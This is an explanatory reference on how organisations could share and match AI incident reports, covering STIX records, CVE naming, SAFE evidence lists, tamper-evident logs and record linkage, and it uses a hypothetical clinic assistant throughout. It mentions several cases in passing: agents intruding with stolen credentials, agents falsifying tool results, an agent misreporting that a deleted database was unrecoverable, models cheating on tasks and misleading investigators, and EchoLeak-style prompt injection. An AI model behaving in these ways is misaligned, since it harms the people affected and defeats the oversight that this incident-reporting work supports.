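A STIX sighting lets one organisation tell others that it has seen something they described. OASIS's *Sighting of an Indicator* gives a worked example with two invented companies, Alpha and Beta. Alpha finds a malicious web address on its network and publishes an indicator for it. Beta loads the indicator into its monitoring and finds the same address on its own network less than eight hours after Alpha created the indicator. Beta then publishes a sighting that contains the identifier of Alpha's indicator, Beta's identity, how many times Beta saw the address, and when it first and last saw it.

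This is valuable for matching because Beta doesn't have to describe the problem in its own words, whereas the travel agency, the clinic and the shop each did. If the agency had published a record of an assistant that acted on questions, the clinic and the shop could have attached sightings to it, whatever their staff called the problem.

A sighting doesn't establish that two organisations had the same incident. Alpha and Beta suffered separate intrusions that probably had one source, so their records support a same-cause match. For a same-event match, STIX has a "duplicate-of" relationship, which links two incident records and leaves both intact.

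The STIX definition describes a sighting as a "belief" that something was seen (reproduced in pkg.go.dev, 2020). Recipients may want more than another company's belief, and OASIS's *Sighting of Observed Data* gives an example that also includes the evidence, such as a suspicious file's name, size and hashes. In the Hugging Face case, the equivalent would have been the storage account that both companies found. If Hugging Face had shared it with a small group on 16 July, OpenAI could have replied with a sighting once its responders found the same account. That might have saved only a day or so, but it would have left a record that the storage provider or a regulator could check.

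### The clinic's incident in STIX 2.1

Suppose the clinic has begun to suspect the model and wants to warn other deployers. A simplified record could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "bundle",
  "id": "bundle--5b1f6c1e-2f0a-4d4e-9c57-8a3e1d2b7f10",
  "objects": [
    {
      "type": "identity", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "identity--0c9e4a7d-61b3-4f28-8d15-b7e2a9463c51",
      "created": "2026-03-06T09:00:00.000Z",
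      "modified": "2026-03-06T09:00:00.000Z",
      "name": "Example Clinic",
      "identity_class": "organization",
      "sectors": ["healthcare"]
    },
    {
      "type": "software", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "software--e27d5b90-8c46-4a1f-b3d8-19f6c07a2e84",
      "name": "Booking Assistant", "version": "4.2"
    },
    {
      "type": "incident", "spec_version": "2.1",
      "id": "incident--93a8d1f4-7e25-4b6c-a0f9-5c4d28e1b736",
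      "created_by_ref": "identity--0c9e4a7d-61b3-4f28-8d15-b7e2a9463c51",
      "created": "2026-03-06T09:00:00.000Z",
      "modified": "2026-03-06T09:00:00.000Z",
      "name": "Assistant cancelled an appointment that staff wanted to look up",
      "extensions": {
        "extension-definition--ef765651-680c-498d-9894-99799f2fa126": {
          "extension_type": "property-extension",
          "determination": "suspected",
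          "investigation_status": "open",
          "impacted_entity_counts": {"customer-individual": 1}
        },
        "extension-definition--47b2e6c9-15d0-4e83-9fa7-d60c3b81f25e": {
          "extension_type": "property-extension",
          "assistant_ref": "software--e27d5b90-8c46-4a1f-b3d8-19f6c07a2e84",
          "model_version": "example-model-2026-03-02",
          "system_prompt_version": "clinic-prompt-12",
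          "tool_permissions": ["calendar.read", "calendar.cancel"],
          "harm_to_person": "treatment delayed"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The clinic's identity and the assistant's release number fit standard objects. The standard incident object holds little more than a name and a description, because OASIS created it as a stub for others to extend. OASIS's draft *Incident Extension Suite* (2024) supplies the first extension block, which gives the state of the investigation and the number of people affected. The second block is invented for this example. In practice, the clinic would also have to send a definition of the new fields, since OASIS requires one for every extension.

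| Fact | Where it goes |
| --- | --- |
| Who is reporting | Standard identity object |
| The assistant's name and release | Standard software object |
| What happened, in words | Standard incident object |
| When it happened, and how precise that time is | Event object in the OASIS draft |
| How many people it affected | Incident extension in the OASIS draft |
| The model version behind the assistant | New extension |
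| The system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) | New extension |
| What the assistant had permission to do | New extension |
| The patient's delayed treatment | New extension, though the draft has a broad category for damage to others |

A second software object could hold the model's name and version. But a program couldn't determine from the record that one piece of software ran inside the other, or whether the "version" was an exact release or a name covering several releases.

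Two details of the OASIS draft would help any exchange of AI incident records. A reporter can state whether a time is accurate to the minute or only to a coarser unit, so a program comparing records can allow the right margin. Under the draft, readers should also treat a missing count of victims as information withheld, so a reporter who means that nobody was affected has to enter zero.

Since 2025, several people have proposed AI additions to STIX, mostly for prompts. David Greenwood of dogesec, a threat intelligence company, defines a STIX object called "ai-prompt" that holds only the prompt's text. The analyst's judgement about the text's intent goes into a separate indicator, which can link to an ATLAS technique, so the judgement can change without altering the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks an attack into components, such as the file that carried it and its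 intended effect, and recommends sharing these in STIX instead of raw prompts. Taehun and Hwankuk's *A STIX Schema Design for Interoperable Feature Sharing Among AI Security Models* adds a model's name and identifier to indicators, but these identify the model inside a security tool, not one that caused an incident.

The MISP Project's catalogue includes an object called "ai-chat-prompt". *MISP object template format* (Dulaunoy and Iklody, 2023) describes the simple templates that MISP objects follow, which are kept in a public directory. Greenwood's object and MISP's are probably the same thing under different names, and a program will treat them as unrelated until someone writes a translation. Model versions and permissions could easily end up with conflicting names too. OASIS keeps a common repository for extension definitions, which seems the obvious place to agree on one name for each.

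The best starting point for the content of such an extension is probably *Beyond Predictable Paths*, by Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026). Drawing on 23 experts, they list 17 elements that a report on a compromised AI agent should cover. They separate the tools an agent could use from those it did use, and the autonomy its designers allowed from the autonomy it exercised. In the clinic's case, a report would record the assistant's permission to cancel appointments separately from its use of that permission. Their list also includes full message histories and authentication tokens, which would be dangerous to circulate. They acknowledge that what an organisation logs has to differ from what it discloses, but leave open what to disclose.

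### Attackers, indicators and chance

Threat intelligence is designed for incidents that have an attacker. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes its tactics as things "the adversary" is trying to do. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that conventional security reporting is meant for cases where a malicious outsider exploits a vulnerability and the operator suffers the harm. The incident with the clinic's assistant involved no attacker. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, so the record would have had to list OpenAI as both the source and a victim.

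STIX is more flexible than the ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues. The OASIS draft states that an event need not involve an attacker, and gives a mistake by a user or administrator as an example. STIX can therefore carry a report of an accident, but ATT&CK and ATLAS have few suitable terms for describing one.

Sharing indicators also depends on each indicator being dangerous everywhere. A malicious web address is a threat on any network, so everyone who receives it can block it. Greenwood points out that a prompt can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, depending on what the system can reach. An accident may involve no bad input at all. The clinic's receptionist asked an ordinary question, which no other deployer would want to block. The useful thing to share is the combination of model version, permission and type of request that led to the cancellation.

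Model files are an exception. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the hashes of four malicious files from two Hugging Face repositories, and anyone who has downloaded a model can check its files against them. An attacker can defeat an exact comparison by changing a single byte, so the paper also recommends methods that give similar files similar codes. But someone who uses a hosted model through a website has no file to check.

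Many AI failures also depend on circumstances that don't exist until the system is running. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) describes software vulnerabilities as static, because they are already in the code before anyone finds them, whereas safety hazards can emerge years after release as society's expectations change. Pustozerova and colleagues add that agents assemble tools and other agents as they work, so every component may behave as expected while the combination fails. A record with space for only one affected product would then be misleading, because no single product is at fault.

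Chance makes sightings harder to interpret. Suppose the faulty model misbehaves on one question in 100. A deployer that tries 100 questions has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99^100), and would need to try about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A report that the fault wasn't found is therefore weak evidence unless it states how many questions the deployer tried.

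The count in a STIX sighting has a similar problem. If the shop's assistant paid 40 wrongful refunds in 4,000 conversations and the clinic's wrongly cancelled two appointments in 200, both failed in 1% of conversations, but the shop's count is 20 times higher. An AI extension should include the number of conversations or attempts, even as a rough estimate, so that large deployers don't appear to have worse models just because they have more conversations.

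### Safety reports and security reports

Kathrin Grosse and Sean McGregor argue in the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* that the safety and security communities need different information. One of their examples of an accident is a traffic camera that misread text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and UK officials then fined an unrelated person. One of their examples of a security incident is an AI trading agent that transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, after someone allegedly fed it fraudulent prompts. Reports of both incidents need to include who was harmed and how. The report of the security incident also needs to include how the attack worked, how difficult it was, and which other products have the same weakness.

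The difference affects when a report can be published. There is little reason to keep a weakness from defenders if attackers already know about it, but if hardly anyone does, publishing it before a repair exists may cause more attacks than it prevents. People who investigate a misread number plate seldom have to weigh these risks.

Grosse and McGregor think the OECD's framework lacks information that security teams need. *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024), which they both worked on, found that none of the framework's 29 criteria covers attackers or their capabilities. But requiring every report to describe an attack would burden people reporting discrimination or a robot injury with questions that don't apply. Grosse and McGregor suggest either adding security questions that appear only when relevant, or flagging security incidents and handling them in a parallel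 process. In both cases, they want a clear way to move a report from safety to security, since it is often uncertain at first whether an incident reveals a vulnerability.

Their premise that all security incidents are harm events is doubtful, because the payment assistant's blocked transfer was a security incident without harm. An exchange that stored security reports as a subtype of harm reports would have no category for the blocked transfer.

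The conditional questions seem better for matching than two parallel processes. An accident at one company and an attack at another can have the same cause, such as a model that follows instructions too readily. If the accident report is public and the attack report is confidential, only someone with access to both can connect them. A shared core of fields, including the model version, would at least let a program flag the pair for that person.

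There is still a good case for starting with security incidents, because companies already have the software and staff to share them and are used to doing so. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that building on this infrastructure is the fastest way to get new standards accepted. The company sells security products, but the argument is plausible. Security incidents also tend to leave exact values such as credentials and hostnames, which produced the Hugging Face match. However, Raunak and Cihon announced two NIST workstreams that will begin together, one updating guidance on attacks against AI and the other covering misuse and malfunction.

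Bieringer and colleagues go much further and call attempts to adapt existing reporting methods "doomed to fail". They argue that security researchers can usually inspect vulnerable software, whereas AI companies keep models and data confidential, so outsiders can't easily reproduce a reported flaw. Many attacks also work on almost any model, which makes it unclear who should be responsible for the problem. These are strong objections to treating a model's flaws exactly like software bugs, but weaker objections to using STIX to record who saw what and when, since recording a sighting doesn't require reproducing the flaw.

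A security exchange would have accepted Hugging Face's first report but might have rejected OpenAI's first alert, which didn't indicate an outside victim. If an exchange begins with security incidents, it should also accept reports of unexplained behaviour by AI agents from the start, or it will miss developers' reports of incidents that victims have reported.

### How well does the sharing work?

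*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators from two leading commercial threat intelligence services with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for 22 attacker groups that both services claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both. When both services did publish the same indicator, one published it about a month after the other on average.

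Low overlap may mean that each service sees a different part of the attackers' activity, or that both miss most of it. The comparison doesn't show which, but it suggests that an AI exchange would be unwise to rely on two members independently submitting the same rare value. Members' reports should name the same model version far more often, so a match on version is weaker evidence.

A month's delay would be worse for AI incidents than for most cyberattacks, because a developer may by then have deleted the records it would need to check, whereas a malicious address may still be worth blocking. An AI exchange could ask developers to preserve the relevant logs as soon as the first report arrives, before anyone has confirmed a match.

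Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services. Poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers expected, and they seemed to choose services mainly to save their analysts' time. An AI exchange with excellent coverage would probably still lose its readers if it sent every member thousands of vague reports.

The CVE system is long established and has more than 530 organisations authorised to issue its numbers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), but it still has trouble with duplicate reports and inconsistent product names. More than 700 people registered for a July 2026 forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery (CVE Program, 2026), where participants described rising workloads, duplicate reports, false positives and problems that AI tools had invented. One speaker said that outsiders report vulnerabilities to companies months after the companies have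 found them themselves. Another said that inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to tell which products a vulnerability affects. The participants chose to attend, so their answers can't establish how common these problems are, but a new AI exchange should expect trouble with duplicates and product names too.

Delay is at least easy to measure if an exchange plans for it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) counts the days between when a CVE number is reserved and when it is published, and uses this as a minimum estimate of how long a vendor knew about a vulnerability before the public did. An AI exchange that stored the date of each report, match and warning could calculate similar delays from its first year.

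### Can an AI flaw have a name?

Some flaws in AI products already have CVE numbers, including EchoLeak and a flaw in TensorFlow, a software library for building models. In October 2025, a working group presented a draft guide on when such flaws should get numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications, not in models. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases its own models, similarly argues that numbering individual models is usually the wrong approach. It points out that a CVE vulnerability has to be a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

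This is sensible for many attacks, because the application's maker can often limit the damage by restricting what the model may do. It would not have helped the three deployers much. Each could have required a human to confirm every purchase, cancellation or refund, but a change in the model had caused all three problems. Giving each application a separate number would have hidden that connection.

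The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* doesn't fill the gap either, because it concerns vulnerabilities that frontier AI companies discover with AI, not misbehaviour by their own models.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a process outside CVE for disclosing AI flaws of every kind, including those unrelated to security. AVID already gives identifiers to problems such as bias, but Krawczyk and colleagues could find only ten reports on its website, two of them from 2025. An identifier is useful only if people who encounter the flaw know the identifier exists and the developer accepts reports about the flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned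 AI risks in their policies.

A software vulnerability's record can list the affected releases, but a hosted AI model may change without a public version number. A name for an AI flaw could instead describe the behaviour and the period in which people observed it.

| Part of the record | Software vulnerability | The flaw behind the three deployers' incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Package name | Developer, model name and access channel |
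| What is affected | Release numbers | Dates, until the developer supplies the exact builds |
| How to check | Compare the installed release with the list | Ask a fixed set of questions and count unwanted actions |
| When it is fixed | From a given release | From a given date, with the failure rate measured afterwards |

Dates alone won't always be enough, because developers may release an update gradually. The three bugs behind the Claude complaints also affected different platforms at different rates. The record needs the access channel and, where possible, the region. Only the developer can use these details to identify the exact build. The developer could make matching much easier by attaching an arbitrary label to each response that changes whenever the model or its serving software does. Two deployers could then compare labels without learning anything about the model.

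Names given early will sometimes be wrong. The Claude complaints, for example, would probably have started with one name and needed three. The exchange should be able to split or merge names while keeping the old ones as pointers, so that earlier reports don't lose their links. The record should also include disagreements. The CVE board has discussed vulnerabilities whose status is permanently disputed, and some participants preferred to publish both positions and let users decide. That would suit AI flaws, because a developer may consider a behaviour intended when a deployer reports it as a fault.

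## What evidence would each organisation need to keep and share?

Every organisation involved in an AI incident would need to keep detailed records of what its systems did. To find a match, it could share only about ten facts, chosen because another organisation is likely to hold them too. Recent proposals focus on the detailed records, mostly to help investigators explain a failure. Investigators need different evidence to recognise the same failure in another company's files, such as a request number or the exact name of a server.

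### The evidence on SAFE's list

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report incidents involving AI agents. Members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence after a reportable event, according to the AI company TinyFish. Its commentary and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* between them name these seven:

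| Evidence | Question it answers | In the clinic's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | What did people tell the system to do? | The receptionist's question and the clinic's standing instructions |
| Traces | What happened, and in what order? | Whether the assistant looked up the appointment before cancelling it |
| Tool calls | What did the system do outside the model? | The cancellation it sent to the calendar |
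| Identities | Which agent acted, and for whom? | The booking assistant, for the receptionist |
| Permissions | What could the agent have done? | Read and cancel appointments |
| Credentials | Which key or password gave it access? | The clinic's calendar key |
| Human approvals | Did a person agree to the action? | No, because the assistant never asked |

Permissions and actions need separate entries because, as Goli (2026) points out in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, security teams may know what an agent is allowed to do but be unable to prove what it did. Identities and credentials also need separate entries. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so a log that named only a credential's owner would have identified the wrong party. A record of an approval has to include what the person saw. If the receptionist had clicked "yes" to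 "Update the calendar?", that would hardly have meant she agreed to a cancellation.

Most of this evidence passes through the harness, the software that assembles a model's inputs and carries out its tool calls. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness is an agent's flight recorder. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends that engineers save a snapshot of everything the model received, the source of each part and a hash of the configuration, all in storage that the agent cannot rewrite. But when an agent runs programs on someone else's computer, the harness records the command but not all of its effects. Some of the logs that Hugging Face used to reconstruct its intrusion came from an outside machine.

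### Explaining a failure takes more than matching it

Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident, then identify the evidence that would test each one. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it, such as its training, its system prompt and the code around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as the tools and information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that a model thinks as a person does.

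In the clinic's case, the model update is a system factor, the permission to cancel is a contextual factor, and treating a question as an order is a cognitive error of understanding. The developer's change log would help test whether the update contributed. The calendar's access settings are evidence about the permission, and the conversation and the model's reasoning trace (what it wrote while working out its answer) are evidence about the misunderstanding. More than one of the three may have contributed, and the clinic holds only some of the evidence.

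Ezell and colleagues also ask for several things that the seven items above leave out:

- the exact versions of the model, the system around it and its tools
- a log of what changed between versions
- settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it

SAFE's reviewers would need much of this evidence anyway. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes reviews that cover models, safeguards, tools, the environment they run in, monitoring, human operations and suppliers.

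According to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, describe what happened but omit details that would explain how and why Copilot complied with the hidden instructions. An investigator would want the malicious email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for Copilot's defences. Two companies that only wanted to know whether they had received the same attack could compare a distinctive part of the email.

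Ezell and colleagues would have reports contain versions, basic facts about tools and, where appropriate, redacted logs, while developers and deployers keep complete logs for investigators who ask. This division also suits the two types of analysis that Sidhu and colleagues distinguish. Investigators need complete logs to find the cause of a single incident, but analysts looking for patterns need records short and consistent enough to compare across thousands of incidents.

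### What governments might require

GovAI recommends that policymakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something. Both would help with matching. If each company chooses what to keep, a developer may delete its records of an incident even though the deployer has kept its own.

The voluntary US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. The fifth is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the guidance calls for reconstructing what agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs and analysing root causes.

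The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker's planted instructions directed the agent, the agencies do not treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. To classify an event, an organisation therefore needs the prompts and any outside text that the agent read. If one payment assistant sends money because of planted instructions and another does so for no apparent reason, the bank's records of the two payments could look identical.

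Some of the agencies' security guidance also affects evidence. They recommend routing an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, and an operator can later check a victim's report against the gateway's log. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Deleting a machine after its only run also deletes its local logs, so the operator has to copy them elsewhere first.

The guidance says developers should also have a channel for reports from affected third parties. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance still leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The worry is reasonable, at least where evidence is concerned, because a reporting channel works much better if the victim can supply something the developer can search for, and many victims don't know that an AI agent was involved.

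Organisations may also learn of an incident late. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, Hoefer writes. Under a 30-day retention default, a customer's trace could have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept data for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, but this doesn't help if it detects the violation after the ordinary deadline.

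### The identifiers that would do most

| Identifier | Who can supply it | Why it may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and exact version | Developer | The deployer knows only a name that covers several releases |
| Access channel | User or deployer | The reporting form has no field for it |
| Agent identity | Deployer | The agent works through a person's account |
| Session or request number | Developer or deployer | Users can't find it, and tools never receive it |
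| Tool and server names, with versions | Deployer or tool provider | Each company uses its own nicknames |
| Outside accounts touched | Account host, victim or operator | The operator doesn't know where the agent went |
| Time of each action | Everyone with a log | Clocks drift, and logs omit the time zone |

A request number is the best evidence for a same-event match. Suppose the clinic's developer handles 1,000 calls a second to one model version. If the clinic knows the time only to the minute, 60,000 calls could match. If it knows the time to a tenth of a second, 100 could. The clinic's account name would probably reduce either group to a handful, but the request number identifies a single call. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI already lets users include a conversation identifier when they report a problem.

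The deployer often doesn't pass the request number on. The calendar provider receives a cancellation with the clinic's key and can't tell which model call led to it. If the harness sent the request number with every tool call, the calendar's log would contain it too. Software engineers already use this technique to follow one request through many services, so what's missing is mostly agreement on where to put the number.

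The organisations' clocks don't need to match exactly if both logged the same event. If the clinic recorded the cancellation at 10:42:17 and the calendar provider at 10:42:21, an investigator can add about four seconds to the clinic's other times. If the records don't state their time zones, though, they could appear to be hours apart.

Few AI agents yet have identities that outsiders can check. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and keeping a trusted registry of agents, according to TechInformed. A service could then check which agent sent a request, not just which company's account it came from.

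This would work well for agents that stay within their task, but one that has strayed may use a stolen password or a borrowed account instead of its own certificate. The guidance also describes an attacker who manipulates a trusted agent into acting for them. The log then shows a legitimate identity, and nothing looks wrong. The more reliable attribution GovAI wants will therefore need evidence that the agent can't control, such as the gateway's record of outgoing connections.

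For systems with several agents, the guidance suggests combining the agents' logs into one that people can read, including reasoning traces and tool use, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The combined log should still label each entry with the agent that produced it. Otherwise an investigator may know, for example, that the system cancelled an appointment but not which agent misread the question and which passed on the instruction.

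### Genuine and complete records

An organisation can make changes to a log detectable by chaining its entries together with hashes. For each entry, the system computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where eₙ is the content of the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous one, ‖ joins the two and H is the hash function. If someone alters or removes an old entry, every later hash stops fitting. A person with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain or cut off its end, so the operator should also lodge the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals. An auditor can then detect any change to entries older than the last deposit.

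A hash chain protects only what the system recorded. Agents in OpenAI's tests falsified some tool results, and a hash chain would have preserved those false results. It also can't reveal an action that was never logged.

An investigator needs another party's records to check a trace for missing entries. If the calendar provider logged 50 calls from the clinic's assistant and the clinic's trace contains 48 of them, the trace lacks at least two. For larger logs, a sample is enough. If 100 of the provider's calls, drawn at random, all appear in the trace, it is unlikely that 3% or more are missing, because a sample of that size would miss such a gap only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion used random messages in a similar way. This check cannot be used for actions that left no record elsewhere.

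Ordinary processing can also damage evidence. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA warns against feeding every log into one analytics platform and treating that platform as the official record. If the platform alters entries on arrival and no other copy survives, the original detail is lost. Whoever collects the evidence should keep the original, record its hash and note who has handled it since. NIST's *Incident Response* resource list includes guides on chain of custody and preserving digital evidence, which a standard for AI incidents can borrow from.

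### What the model said about itself

Records of AI incidents mix three kinds of statement that an investigator has to distinguish. An observation is a record made by a component outside the model's control, such as the calendar provider's entry for the cancellation. The model's own account is whatever it wrote about its actions, either in its reasoning at the time or in answer to a later question. An inference is a conclusion a person or program draws from other evidence, such as that Monday's update caused the mistake.

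The model's account can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote about cheating on a task before they did it, but warn that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, go further and argue that reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that science lacks reliable ways to minimise the problem. Suspecting deception in every calendar error seems excessive, but caution is still justified because a model's account can be mistaken. For example, the Replit agent wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the database it had deleted.

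If investigators question a model afterwards, its answers are usually even weaker evidence. A new session typically has no memory of the old one, so the model is explaining a log it was given.

SAFE's draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and that a belief that the environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. Anthropic's change of mind about its July incidents illustrates why this rule is sensible.

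### A short record for matching

The ten fields below are this reference's synthesis of these proposals, and no organisation has adopted them. An organisation would send the short record within a day or two and keep the fuller evidence for people who have a reason to ask for it. The entries are for the hypothetical clinic, which fills in the record on Friday 6 March 2026, three days after its assistant cancelled the appointment.

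| Field | The clinic's entry | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Record number and contact | CLINIC-0017, IT duty desk | Assigned by the clinic |
| 2. Time of the action | 3 March 2026, 10:42:17 UTC, accurate to five seconds | Observed in the clinic's log |
| 3. Model and version | example-model-2026-03-02 | Observed in the model's response |
| 4. Access channel and region | Developer's programming interface, Europe | Observed in the clinic's settings |
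| 5. Product and release | Booking Assistant 4.2 | Observed in the clinic's settings |
| 6. Agent, session or request number | Request 7f3a91; no separate agent identity exists | Observed in the model's response |
| 7. Tools and servers called | Calendar service, cancel function | Observed in the trace |
| 8. Outside accounts and systems touched | None known | Inferred from the trace |
| 9. Request, action and effect | Staff asked about an appointment; the assistant cancelled it; treatment delayed; no sign of an attacker | Observed, except the last part, which is inferred |
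| 10. Evidence held, and when it expires | Prompts, trace and calendar log, until March 2027; developer's copy may expire on 2 April | Observed; developer's date inferred from its policy |

The developer can search for the request number, find the model call and pause deletion of its own trace. The clinic's report and the developer's log now form a same-event match. If the travel agency and the shop have also sent records, the developer will see that all three list the same version and describe a question followed by an unwanted action. That is enough to start testing for a shared cause. To confirm one, the developer would need the fuller evidence, including the prompts, and would want to ask the previous version the same questions.

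There is no field for the cause because entries in the first few days would be guesses. The clinic would have guessed a calendar fault. There is no severity field either, because people rate severity inconsistently. Field 9 instead records the effect in plain words and keeps harm and attackers separate.

Each blank entry should state a reason: "not known" if the answer may turn up, "does not exist" if nobody needs to look for it, or "withheld" if someone could ask for it. The record omits the patient's name and the calendar key itself. The remaining fields could still identify people in some incidents, and organisations may need to disguise account names before comparing them.

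### The cost of keeping everything

Text is cheap for a small deployer to store. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 sessions a day and each trace takes up four megabytes, or roughly a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). After a year the deployer holds about 1.5 terabytes, which costs about $30 a month to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Saving 200 half-megabyte screenshots per session would add about $730 a month. A developer with 100 million equally long sessions a day would pay about $3 million a month to store a year of text, and making all of it quickly searchable would cost more.

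Organisations can reduce storage costs by storing different kinds of evidence differently. CISA's guidance separates logs that must stay searchable from those that can move to cheaper storage and those that need protection from any change. Help Net Security reports that the US federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. A clinic that took six weeks to suspect the model would still have its evidence on that schedule. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend from a user's account. The ten-field record is so small that storage costs are no reason to delete it.

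Deleting logs can be expensive as well. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that a company that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may suspend a whole system unnecessarily. If the clinic could list every cancellation since Monday's update, it could ring the affected patients and switch off only one function. For most deployers, storage cost is therefore a weak objection to keeping logs. Privacy and the risk that a court will demand the logs are better reasons to hesitate.

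### Models that nobody logs

Open-weight models are a more serious problem. Their developers can't observe what happens on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, not only the companies that train models. Some of the incidents could be severe. Matias and Zhang note that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device.

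A responsible deployer of an open-weight model can still log everything that passes through its harness. It can also identify the model more exactly than most customers of a hosted service can, because it can compute a hash of the model file. A modified or compressed copy will have a different hash, so the record should also name the original model.

People who use agents for crime are unlikely to keep logs for investigators, so the evidence has to come from victims, cloud hosts and the providers of any tools the agent used. Their records would probably have "not known" in the model field, but the records could still match on an account, a server name or a time.

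### Incidents without the listed evidence

TinyFish argues that by listing the evidence a proper incident record must contain, SAFE would make an event without that evidence "institutionally invisible".

SAFE's list sets out what members must preserve after an event. It isn't a test that a report has to pass, but the effect TinyFish describes could arise without one. An analyst with 500 complete records and 500 complaints with no supporting records will probably study the complete ones, so the findings would reflect the companies with the best logging rather than the people closest to the harm. A company might even decide that it is safest to log nothing.

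An exchange could avoid much of this by accepting any report with a date and a description of what happened. The clinic's patient, for instance, could supply a contact, the day of the missed appointment and its effect on her treatment, even if she had never heard of the booking assistant. The exchange should also publish how often each kind of reporter leaves each field empty. If most reports from clinics lacked a model version, the exchange should still count them, and the gap would be a reason to look at what suppliers tell clinics.

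## How can reports be matched when they share no identifier?

When two reports share no request number or account name, an investigator can still match them by combining weaker clues, such as the model version, the date and the kind of failure. These clues usually produce a shortlist of possible matches but seldom confirm one. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the end of the Second World War, mostly to link health and population records. Investigators can use their methods, known as record linkage, to calculate how much weight to give each clue.

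### What each clue is worth

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalised the standard method between 1967 and 1969, according to *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage* (Asher, Resnick and colleagues, 2020). A program compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if the records describe the same thing, and the second, u, is the chance that it agrees if they don't. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the record-linkage program Splink, explains m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors lower m. Common values raise u, so agreement on a person's sex barely raises the chance of a match, while agreement on a rare surname raises it much more.

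The calculation starts with the prior odds, meaning the odds that two records match before anyone has compared them. Each field that agrees multiplies the odds by m/u:

odds of a match = prior odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

Suppose a regulator and an incident database each hold 1,000 reports, and exactly one incident appears in both. Only one of the million possible pairs is a match, so the prior odds are about one in a million. The values of m and u below are assumptions.

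| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Odds so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | | | 0.000001 to 1 |
| Model version | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.0000095 to 1 |
| Same week | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.00043 to 1 |
| Failure type | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.007 to 1 |
| Account name | 0.60 | 0.000001 | 600,000 | 4,100 to 1 |

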